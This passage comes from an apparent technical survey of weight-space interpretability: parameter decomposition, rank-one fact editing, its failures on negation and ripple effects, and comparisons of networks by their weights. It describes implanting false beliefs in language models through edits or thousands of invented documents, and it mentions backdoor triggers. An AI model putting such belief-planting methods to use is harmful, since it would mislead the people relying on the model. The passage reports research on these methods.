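| Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
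| A | 2 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | 0 |

B and C cancel, so removing both does no harm, but removing either one alone does. The same happens with A and C on the input 3. This split is a lookup table with one entry per input. Someone could build such a table for any network, with one part for every training example, from its outputs alone.

If every combination has to work, B and C also count as needed on the input 1. Each input then needs three parts, while a single part with the weight 2 does the same job. The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If they keep every part that either of two inputs needs, both inputs should still give the right output. Under the looser test, this fails in the lookup table, where keeping only A and B changes the answer for 1 to 4.

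### Requirements and losses

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for the parts, and training enforces them with a loss made of five terms:

L = ½L_adv + ½L_rand + αL_few + βL_freq + γL_left

| Requirement | How training enforces it |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | L_left is the average squared entry of the leftover Δ |
| Each token needs few parts | L_few adds up gᵖ over all the parts |
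| Unneeded parts can go in any combination | L_rand and L_adv compare predictions before and after removals |
| Each part is simple | Every part is rank-one, and L_freq penalises parts that many tokens need |

The constants α, β and γ set how much the last three terms count. To test removals, training keeps a fraction m of each part, where

m = g + (1 − g)r

and r lies between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays whole whatever r is, while a part with g = 0 can shrink to any size. For L_rand, the values of r are random. For L_adv, an adversary adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the predictions as wrong as it can. Both terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, which is 0 when they are the same. The leftover Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model must also work without it.

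The exponent p in L_few falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.01 still adds about 0.16 to L_few, so training tends to push small importances to zero.

L_freq discourages two unrelated jobs from sharing one rank-one part, which can sometimes happen. Bushnaq and colleagues saw parts that did one thing when the input pointed along the direction they read and something else when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a part does not reduce the number of parts needed for each token, so L_freq adds a penalty of s × log₂(1 + s) for each part that is needed for s tokens. Splitting a part needed for 100 tokens into two parts needed for 50 tokens each lowers the total penalty from about 666 to about 567.

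### Three versions of the method

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They started from the principle that the shortest accurate description is best. Describing a network unit by unit is accurate but long, and many units have several unrelated jobs. In their version, each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network, so one part could cover a job spread over several layers. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each part affected the output. They then ran the network with only the highest-scoring parts and trained those parts to reproduce the original output. In three toy networks with known mechanisms, they recovered the right parts with small errors. One of these networks had a layer with fewer units than features, and each part they found in that network handled a single feature.

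If every part has a complete set of weights, 10,000 parts of a network with 67 million weights take 670 billion numbers to store. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged this version impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to training settings. They switched to rank-one parts of single matrices, which take only two lists of numbers each, and replaced the gradient estimates with the second network and random removals. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* covers models slightly larger and more complex than the first version could handle.

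Random removals can miss a bad combination because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each move an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Keeping a random fraction of each part typically changes the total by about 0.3, but keeping all the parts that push up and removing all the others changes it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random removals alone, an adversary could find combinations that made the predictions worse than random guessing. Their 2026 version therefore includes the adversary in training. It also adds the penalty on frequently needed parts.

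Even a good decomposition can't be expected to resist an adversary completely, because features that share units interfere slightly with one another, and there could be thousands of these small effects. When Bushnaq and colleagues test a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same combination on a whole batch of text. The adversary can't tune its choice to the noise on one input, so it has to find faults that recur.

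### A language model in 9,972 parts

They trained a four-block model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They then decomposed 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million weights in total, but not the tables that convert tokens to lists of numbers and back. Of the 38,912 parts available to the decomposition, only 9,972 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, to process each token.

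The complete list of parts contains at best slightly fewer numbers than the weights. A part of an attention matrix takes 1,536 numbers and a part of a feed-forward matrix takes 3,840, so all 9,972 parts hold between 15 and 38 million. Explaining a single token requires far fewer numbers, because it uses only 205 parts, which hold less than a million.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text with different parts in place:

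| Parts in place | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
| All the parts, without the leftover | 2.72 |
| Needed parts, with random fractions of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. By the same measure, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder reduced its performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training, although comparisons between different models are rough.

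The decomposition holds up much less well against an adversary. The more steps the adversary takes to improve its combination, the further the predictions move from the original ones:

| Adversary's steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the predictions at 160 steps are far worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary can weaken only parts that the second network scores as less than fully needed. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted a more robust decomposition, but they don't know how much robustness an explanation needs. They suggest that it may be enough for the decomposition to withstand the removals people would realistically try. That standard is reasonable for someone with a particular edit in mind, but it is harder to apply to a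 general claim about which parts the model uses.

The second network's dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model has. Anyone can inspect the parts, since they come from the model's own weights, but the information about when each part matters is in the second network, which nobody has explained.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders for the same model and replaced all four feed-forward layers with them at once. For a given number of active parts or features, their decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did. They counted in three ways, because a transcoder feature and a rank-one part are different kinds of object, and the result was the same each time.

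However, the training favoured the decomposition, which had been trained to preserve the model's final predictions, as measured by the test, while the transcoders had been trained to copy each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the decomposition lost its overall lead. These transcoders tended to do well only under the conditions they had been trained for, such as receiving activations free of errors from earlier layers. The decomposition was less sensitive to changes in those conditions.

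Its advantage is clearer when there is room for more parts. A transcoder with a larger list of features uses nearly all of them, often by splitting a broad feature into narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with half, one, two and four times the original number of available parts, but each time between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active at least once in a million tokens. The removal test keeps this number steady. If two parts did the same job, an input that needed only one of them would get too large an output when both were present, as with A and B in the lookup table.

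Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test to compare how easy the parts are to interpret. They gave a language model several excerpts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and it had to pick out the odd one. The parts did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided that the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### How the model predicts "her"

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that would keep this prediction, even against an adversary. They found a circuit of 150 parts and traced its two strongest paths.

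One path carries information about gender, starting with two parts of the first block's feed-forward layer that respond to "princess". One of them also responds to female names and other words about women, but it is active in unrelated contexts too, perhaps especially scientific ones. In the fourth block, one attention part reads the gender signal at "princess" and another writes it at "lost". The parts that direct attention back to "princess" are active on almost every token, so this attention to the previous word seems to be routine. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the part that writes the signal, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

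In the other path, several parts in the first block respond to "lost" and feed a verb detector in the third block. The detector activates a part that makes pronouns such as "her" more likely. Its response depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it responds strongly to the first "like" and only weakly to the second.

Without the adversary, the search found a circuit of only six parts, which correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones on these two paths. The probability of "her" depends on what happens to the parts outside each circuit:

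| Parts outside the circuit | 150-part circuit | Six-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random fractions kept | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversary's choice kept | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown", but the adversary can destroy that prediction by changing only the parts outside the circuit, so the six are not the whole mechanism. With everything else removed, both circuits give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that they leave out parts that make other words more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 parts. They suspect that many published circuits look simpler than the real computation, because researchers usually test a circuit only with everything outside it switched off at once.

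For "The prince lost his crown", the search found 160 parts. They include 95 of the princess circuit's 150 parts, at the same positions, but not the ones that carry femaleness. A six-part circuit for the prince sentence predicts "his" even when the input is the princess sentence, so "his" may be the model's default.

### Splitting only what one task uses

Decomposing all the weights of a large model would take an enormous amount of computing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) instead decomposes only the weights the model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

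Running the ordinary method on those inputs alone would leave each part's weights arbitrary along any direction in which the inputs don't vary, so removing a part could have unpredictable effects on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of text. On the chosen inputs, the adversary can remove the leftover Δ, so the rank-one parts must account for the model's behavior without it. On ordinary text, Δ always stays in place and holds the model's other abilities, undivided. The penalty on needed parts applies to both streams, which discourages the parts from interfering with how the model processes ordinary text.

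They tested this on the same four-block model, using CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They found 1,638 parts, using about 7% of the computing that the complete decomposition needed. A model with only these parts diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS, but by at least 2 on other kinds of text. On English, it often predicted "the". Many of these parts also work on text other than CSS, so they don't form a separate CSS module.

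Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a model with 12 blocks, using only two inputs, the common Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They found 248 parts. Some mattered for only one of the lines, and editing these changed how the model completed that line.

### Whether there is one right split

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) object in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't specify which parts the model uses. The two-pair matrix is an example, since its weights allow both the split by pairs and the split by columns. But the earlier methods also select for parts that are rarely needed together on real text, which is enough to choose between those two splits. It is harder to tell whether weights and text together leave only one good decomposition.

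Repeated runs suggest that decomposing the same model often doesn't produce the same parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey quote figures for complete decompositions of the four-block model from different random starts. When each part was paired with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that parts write and 0.51 for those they read. A score of 1 would mean that every part had an exact counterpart. Their own decompositions of the two Python lines in this model agreed much better between two runs, especially on the directions that parts read. When they decomposed each line separately, they also found close matches for 69 of the 77 parts from the joint decomposition. The agreement may be better here because a narrow task allows fewer alternatives.

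Some jobs also have no unique split. Suppose a group of weights copies two inputs unchanged, so its matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). One split has a part for each input. Another has one part for the direction (1, 1) and one for (1, −1), and any other pair of directions at right angles works equally well. If every input uses both dimensions, each split needs two parts, so the requirement to use few parts doesn't favor any of them. The two parts would then do an identifiable job together, but neither would mean much alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping parts that tend to matter at the same time, but they seldom used it because most single parts were easy enough to interpret.

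Cao and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity by tying each part to a feature in the activations. They train a sparse list of features to reproduce the activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and each feature switches one part on or off. If g is 1 when a part's feature is active and 0 otherwise, the parts' combined output for an input x is

g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + … + g_C(v_C · x)u_C

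Training compares this with the output of the original matrix. It doesn't have to wait for the effect on the model's final predictions, which Cao and colleagues think makes the method easier to use in large models. They decomposed one matrix from each of three models and gave the parts an intruder test, in which random guessing scores 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
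| Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In the two larger models, the adversarial method's parts were hardly better than chance. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised the score to 0.53 for GPT-2, but only to 0.22 for Gemma and 0.26 for Qwen. These scores are a reason to doubt Bushnaq and colleagues' claim, when they announced the method, that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The method may be able to score higher, though, because Cao and colleagues used the same penalty strength for needed parts in all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues had warned that this setting often needs tuning.

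The new method also drops two earlier requirements: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that training test the removal of different combinations of parts. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to a transcoder, its parts became harder to interpret in all three models. They still think the removal test could be valuable, because it should prevent feature splitting and make parts easier to edit separately. Without the removal test, their method is close to a transcoder. They show that a transcoder is the special case of their method where the direction that detects a feature is also the direction that its part reads. Their method could therefore share the transcoder's weakness of giving the right outputs by the wrong steps.

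### Do the parts govern particular steps?

Ramsey complained that no weight governs a particular step of a computation in the way that a rule in a conventional program does. Braun and colleagues suggest how a part of the weights could. They contend that if a network uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue, one direction in the space of all its weights implements this fact, even if the mechanism is spread over many units and layers. Weakening the weights along that direction should affect only the answers that use the fact. It would then make sense to ask whether the fact contributed to a given answer. Ramsey and his co-authors denied that this question made sense for their 16-sentence network.

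Some parts found in language models come close to this. In the second block of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one part of the query matrix responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects predictions only after words such as "it" or "there", which two parts of the key matrix detect. Together, the three parts recognise phrases like "it is" and "there is", and we can identify the tokens on which they do so.

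Cao and colleagues found similar parts when they decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. They compared the parts with a known circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Several parts matched steps in that circuit, including one that responds to repeated names. Removing one pair of query and key parts largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head that helps rule out the repeated name. But some parts were less specific than the steps they matched. For example, one part signalled "a token after a name", while the matching step signals "the token after John".

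Other parts are harder to match with a step. In the second block of the four-block model, the query and key parts that attend to recent tokens matter on about 97% and almost 100% of tokens respectively, so they seem more like a constant process than a rule that applies at particular moments. The part that responds to women and to scientific text seems to have at least two jobs. If another run can split the same weights differently, a step that belongs to one part in the first run may belong to several in the second.

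The better cases rebut the argument that stored items can't act separately, at least for some of what these models store. Ramsey later asked for a reason to call such parts representations. We can predict that the model will say "his" if we remove the part that carries femaleness, but we can predict this from what the part reads and writes, without assuming that it stands for anything. The detector for "it is" is a more promising case because it makes mistakes, often linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues saw these false matches in the attention scores but didn't test whether the matches lead to wrong predictions. If they do, the easiest way to predict the model's errors might be to treat these weights as misrepresenting which words belong together.

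## Testing what weights store by changing them

If a group of weights stores a fact, changing those weights should change the model's answers about that fact, including its answers to reworded questions and to questions about what follows from the fact. Unrelated answers should stay the same. A test has to check both, because an edit that makes the model answer "Rome" to every question would also make it say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and an edit too small to have any effect would leave all unrelated answers unchanged.

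### The smallest change that replaces a stored pair

The two-pair matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, −1) turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 3). Suppose we want (1, 1) to give (3, 5) instead. The top row can stay as it is. Whatever we add to the bottom row must have a dot product of 4 with (1, 1), and (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) would all do. Any such addition is a multiple of (1, 1) plus something at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the change larger without affecting the response to (1, 1), so the smallest addition is (2, 2). In general, the smallest change that makes the input k produce the output v is

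Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Here Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the new matrix still turns (1, −1) into (1, 3). Adding (4, 0) to the second row instead would have turned (1, −1) into (1, 7).

The smallest change leaves the other pair unchanged only because the two inputs are at right angles. Suppose a second layer copies the first layer's output, so its matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). It receives (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are not at right angles. Now suppose we restore the first layer and edit the second so that it turns (3, 1) into (3, 5). The smallest change adds a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1.2, 0.4), but it also makes the layer turn (1, 3) into (1, 5.4). A larger change, with the rows (0, 0) and (1.5, −0.5), has the same effect on (3, 1) and still lets the layer copy (1, 3).

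### The formula for editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a formula that finds changes of this second kind. They treated the output matrix of a feed-forward layer as a store that turns keys into values. A key here is a pattern of hidden activations, and has nothing to do with the keys in attention. To make the key k\* produce the value v\*, they replaced W with

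W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

The change is a rank-one matrix. C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already in use. Including it limits the change's effect on the other stored items. If W already fits the stored pairs with the least possible squared error, a change Δ increases that error by the sum of the squared lengths of Δk over all the stored keys. Among the changes that map k\* to v\*, the formula gives the one that increases the error least.

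In the copying layer, C has the rows (10, 6) and (6, 10), and C⁻¹k\* is (3/8, −1/8). This is at right angles to (1, 3), so the formula gives the change that leaves the other pair's output unchanged. For the first layer, where the inputs are at right angles and equally long, it gives the smallest change. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so the formula can't leave all their outputs unchanged. It keeps the total change to those outputs low, which protects the outputs of common keys more than those of rare ones.

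To compute k\*, Meng and colleagues put various random openings before the subject's name, such as "Space Needle", and averaged the layer's hidden activations at the name's last token. They used gradient descent to find the new value, v\*, an output that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty discouraged outputs that changed how the model completed "Space Needle is a". This method did not require them to read the old value from the weights.

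### The first results

To choose a layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the original activity to see which parts raised the probability again. Restoring the outputs of about ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at the last token of the name raised it by up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points.

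They then tried to insert 7,500 false facts, one at a time. An edit counted as a success if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. For neighbouring subjects where the old answer was still correct, that answer had to remain more probable than the new one.

| Method | New answer ahead | Ahead after rewording | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
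| Retraining one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Retraining one layer with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan stayed the same. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so Meng and colleagues concluded that the model stores the two directions separately.

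### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

The edits generalised best in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were also strongest on average. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the facts were stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this match held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J completed correctly. In most layers, the strength of a fact's tracing effect barely correlated with how well editing that layer changed the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing effects were hardly more useful for predicting how well edits erased or strengthened a fact.

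Hase and colleagues' edits scored above 96% in every layer they tried except the last. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. The copying layer shows how this is possible. It stored neither pair, yet editing it has exactly the same effect on every input as editing the first layer. A language model isn't linear like this, but its layers all add to the same running total, so one layer can add enough to outweigh several others.

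Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which may be a different question from where to intervene, and Hase and colleagues don't conclude that it is useless. The rank-one formula also works on any matrix with a suitable C, whatever the matrix did before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can serve as a memory of this kind, and applies the formula to a language model with a different architecture.

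Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a broader behaviour, truthful answering. Earlier researchers had picked out the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Simple edits worked much better at these heads than at random ones, but this was because the simple edits were poor. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well as the chosen 16, and both did nearly as well as retraining every head. When they edited randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the 24 they tried were also enough on their own.

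### What follows from an edited fact

If an edit changes which team a model says a footballer plays for, the model's answers about the footballer's league should also change, but its answers about their nationality should not. Researchers call these knock-on changes ripple effects, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the ones an edit should cause from accidental ones. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods such as the rank-one edit score below 50% on average in tests of ripple effects, and fail most often when the model has to draw a logical conclusion or combine facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and reports scores of 0.33 and 0.50 on logical conclusions.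 These scores are based on only nine and eight facts, respectively.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English". All nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets, and also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

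How these edits work helps explain the failure. A model that reads from left to right has the same activations at "Darrieux" with or without a later "not", so the edited layer writes the same value in both cases. Only later steps can take "not" into account, and nothing in the search for v\* favored a value that works properly with those steps.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more distant consequences with 24 false facts, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. When they used AlphaEdit, a later relative of the rank-one method, to insert the false facts, the model's answers mostly didn't reflect them. The task was hard for AlphaEdit because the researchers had to break several paragraphs of background into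 single-sentence edits.

Training on 40,000 invented documents that assumed the false fact, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, often made models accept it. The models used most of the facts in other tasks and defended them in an argument. Facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Weights can therefore store a new fact that works much like an old one. This experiment does not show which weights store it, because gradient descent determined the changes.

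### Realistic questions and many edits

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests had overstated even the basic success rate of edits. Many of those tests fed the model the correct answer word by word, so one mistake couldn't lead to another, and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. When models had to answer ordinary questions unaided, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The rank-one method succeeded 58.5% of the time on Llama 2. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which an editing method scored 51.5% after 1,000 edits when the test compared probabilities, but 1.8% when the model had to write the answer.

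Edits also interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues found that average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most methods that change weights performed poorly at inserting whole events even in a single edit, and failed almost completely when edits were made one after another.

Some of the damage from editing barely shows up on general tests. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with MEMIT, which extends the rank-one method to many facts and several layers. Accuracy on a general multiple-choice test fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. But the model became worse at choosing correctly between its own answer and a document that contradicted it, even for facts that had not been edited. When it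 answered questions using retrieved documents, some of them misleading, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%.

MEMIT changed five matrices. When Anand applied each change alone, it had almost no effect on how the model weighed documents against memory. Undoing any one of the five removed about half the effect of the full edit. The damage therefore came from the changes in combination, and testing each one only on its own would have missed it. In three of the five pairings of model and editing method Anand tested, general ability fell to the level of guessing while the edit success score stayed perfect.

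### Edits made with parts of the weights

Another way to choose an edit is to use parameter decomposition and change the direction that one part writes. In the two-pair matrix, making the first pair's part write (3, 5) instead of (3, 1) adds the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2) to the matrix, the same as the smallest change.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited weights by hand in their four-block language model. They found six parts of one feed-forward matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly respond to the same characters elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that makes the model predict the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, as intended.

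The edit also changed other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common form of retraining that adds a small trainable low-rank matrix to the original weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA balanced predicting "o" against preserving predictions on other text better than the hand edit did. With ten, LoRA did better than the hand edit on text near emoticons but not on text in general. Some of the hand edit's side effects may arise in the block between the edited matrix and the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated parts.

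Cao and colleagues tested removal on a larger scale. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each matrix, chose one of its features as a target, and removed the parts with the largest estimated effect on that feature. They divided the change in the target by the change in all the other features, then compared the result with removing the same number of random parts. A ratio of 1 means no better than random:

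| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Ratios above 1 are unsurprising, because Cao and colleagues picked the parts for their effect on the target. But they picked the adversarial method's parts the same way, and those did no better than random ones. Even the best edits had large side effects. On Qwen, the score before comparison with random removals was only 0.053, so by this measure the target changed about a twentieth as much as the other features did. The test also measured only the model's features and did not check its answers.

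### What an edit can show about content

A successful edit shows that the changed weights can control an answer. It doesn't prove that they stored the old one, as the copying layer shows. Removing an existing part is still the better test. It is also better than training a model to stop giving an answer, since the training may add something that suppresses the answer and leave the original store in place.

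The results on negation are more direct evidence of what the weights store. If some weights stood for the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the model should use it to avoid "English" after "is not". The edited weights instead seem to link a name to a word. This is evidence about what the edits put in, but facts that a model learns in training may be stored in a different form. The invented documents produced something closer to a belief, but nobody chose those weight changes by reading the weights.

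None of these results would challenge Ramsey's view. He would find it harder to explain a case in which researchers described a part before editing it, and treating that part as a claim about the world correctly predicted how the edit would affect reworded questions, negations and consequences. Bushnaq and colleagues described their part before editing it, but it concerned a surprised face, which has no consequences to check.

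## Comparing networks by their weights

Editing a network changes a few known weights, but two networks trained separately for the same task usually differ in nearly all their weights. Some of these differences, such as the order of the hidden units, don't affect what the network computes, so a fair comparison has to ignore them.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a similarity score should stay the same under weight symmetries, should not depend on a choice of inputs, and should take little enough computation to be practical for large networks. A score based on chosen inputs could miss a backdoor, which is a hidden response that an attacker has trained a network to give to a rare trigger. A score for Townsend's colour networks must also work across different widths, and ideally across different designs, because those networks had between two and 25 hidden units.

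### Centred kernel alignment

The usual approach is to compare activations instead of weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like Laakso and Cottrell's method, CKA measures how similarly two networks' activations arrange the same inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used scores.

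Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the other network. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The two tables need the same number of rows but not the same number of columns, so the layers can have different widths. Reordering the units, rotating all the points together or multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues used it to find corresponding layers in networks with different random starts and different widths.

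A similarity score that ignores every invertible linear change to the activations is provably useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, a linear change can usually turn any set of activations for those inputs into any other, so every comparison gives the same score.

Their choice means that rescaling one unit changes the score. The original absolute-difference network and its rescaled version give the same outputs, but their CKA score is 0.80 on the inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (5, 5). Laakso and Cottrell's method gave 0.50 on the same inputs.

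The score also depends on the inputs. A unit with fan-in (1, 0) and one with fan-in (0, 1) have a CKA of 1 if every test input has two equal entries, but only 0.25 on those three inputs.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks whose units feed back into one another. On all three tasks, the CKA scores grouped the networks by design. A low score between networks of different designs may therefore reflect how each design shapes activations, even if the networks solve the task in a similar way.

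### Matching hidden units

We can compare two networks of the same design by looking for the order of one network's hidden units that makes their weights most alike. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) does this by maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights. For the absolute-difference network and a copy with its hidden units swapped, this sum is −2 before matching and 6 after. Each network's squared weights also add up to 6, so the match is perfect.

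A standard algorithm quickly finds the best order for the units in a network with one hidden layer. With more hidden layers, the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders, too many to try, so their program improves the order of one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes, but it may miss the best order.

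They checked the matches by blending the two networks' weights, as Kwok and colleagues later did. For two ResNet image-recognition networks trained separately on small photographs, the loss did not rise at any point between one network and the other. For networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, matching lowered the loss of the blends but did not remove the rise. They also constructed a case in which no reordering helps, using weights that training would not ordinarily produce. So when matching works, it works partly because of which solutions gradient descent reaches. It can fail even for trained networks, as it did for Kwok and colleagues' two copies.

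Several later methods extend the idea. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list, then repeatedly matches a group of networks to their average. *Model Merging* (2026) also describes matching several networks at once. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between matched weights as a score, and notes that imperfect matching can only make this score too low.

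Reordering does not correct for scale. Multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 in the absolute-difference network lowers the cosine similarity with the original to 0.66, even when the units are correctly matched. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) first rescales every ReLU unit so that its incoming weights have length 1. This turns both (1, −1) and (10, −10) into (0.71, −0.71), with an outgoing weight of 1.41. Kutomanov then matches units by which sample inputs switch them on, so the result depends on the sample.

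Pairing units one to one also requires the networks to have equal numbers of units. Ainsworth and colleagues assume that the networks have equivalent designs, and *PLeaS* (2024), a method inspired by theirs, makes the same assumption. If a three-unit colour network were paired with a 25-unit one, 22 units would have no partner. Matching O'Brien and Opie's 20 colour networks would have been easy, however, because trying all six orders of units for every pair of networks would have taken only 1,140 comparisons.

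### A table that does not grow with the layer

Another option is to compare WᵀW, where W is the hidden weight matrix. This summary of the weights has one row and one column for each input, so its size doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. The entry for inputs i and j is the sum, over all the hidden units, of the weight from i times the weight from j, so the order of the hidden units doesn't affect it. For every colour network, WᵀW is a 61-by-61 matrix.

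Suppose one layer has the fan-ins (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (1, 0), (0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71). For the first layer, WᵀW has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second layer gives the same matrix, except that rounding makes the last entry 0.71² + 0.71² = 1.01 instead of 1. The second layer is the first with one unit split into two copies, and if each copy's outgoing weights are also 0.71 times the original unit's, the network's output stays the same.

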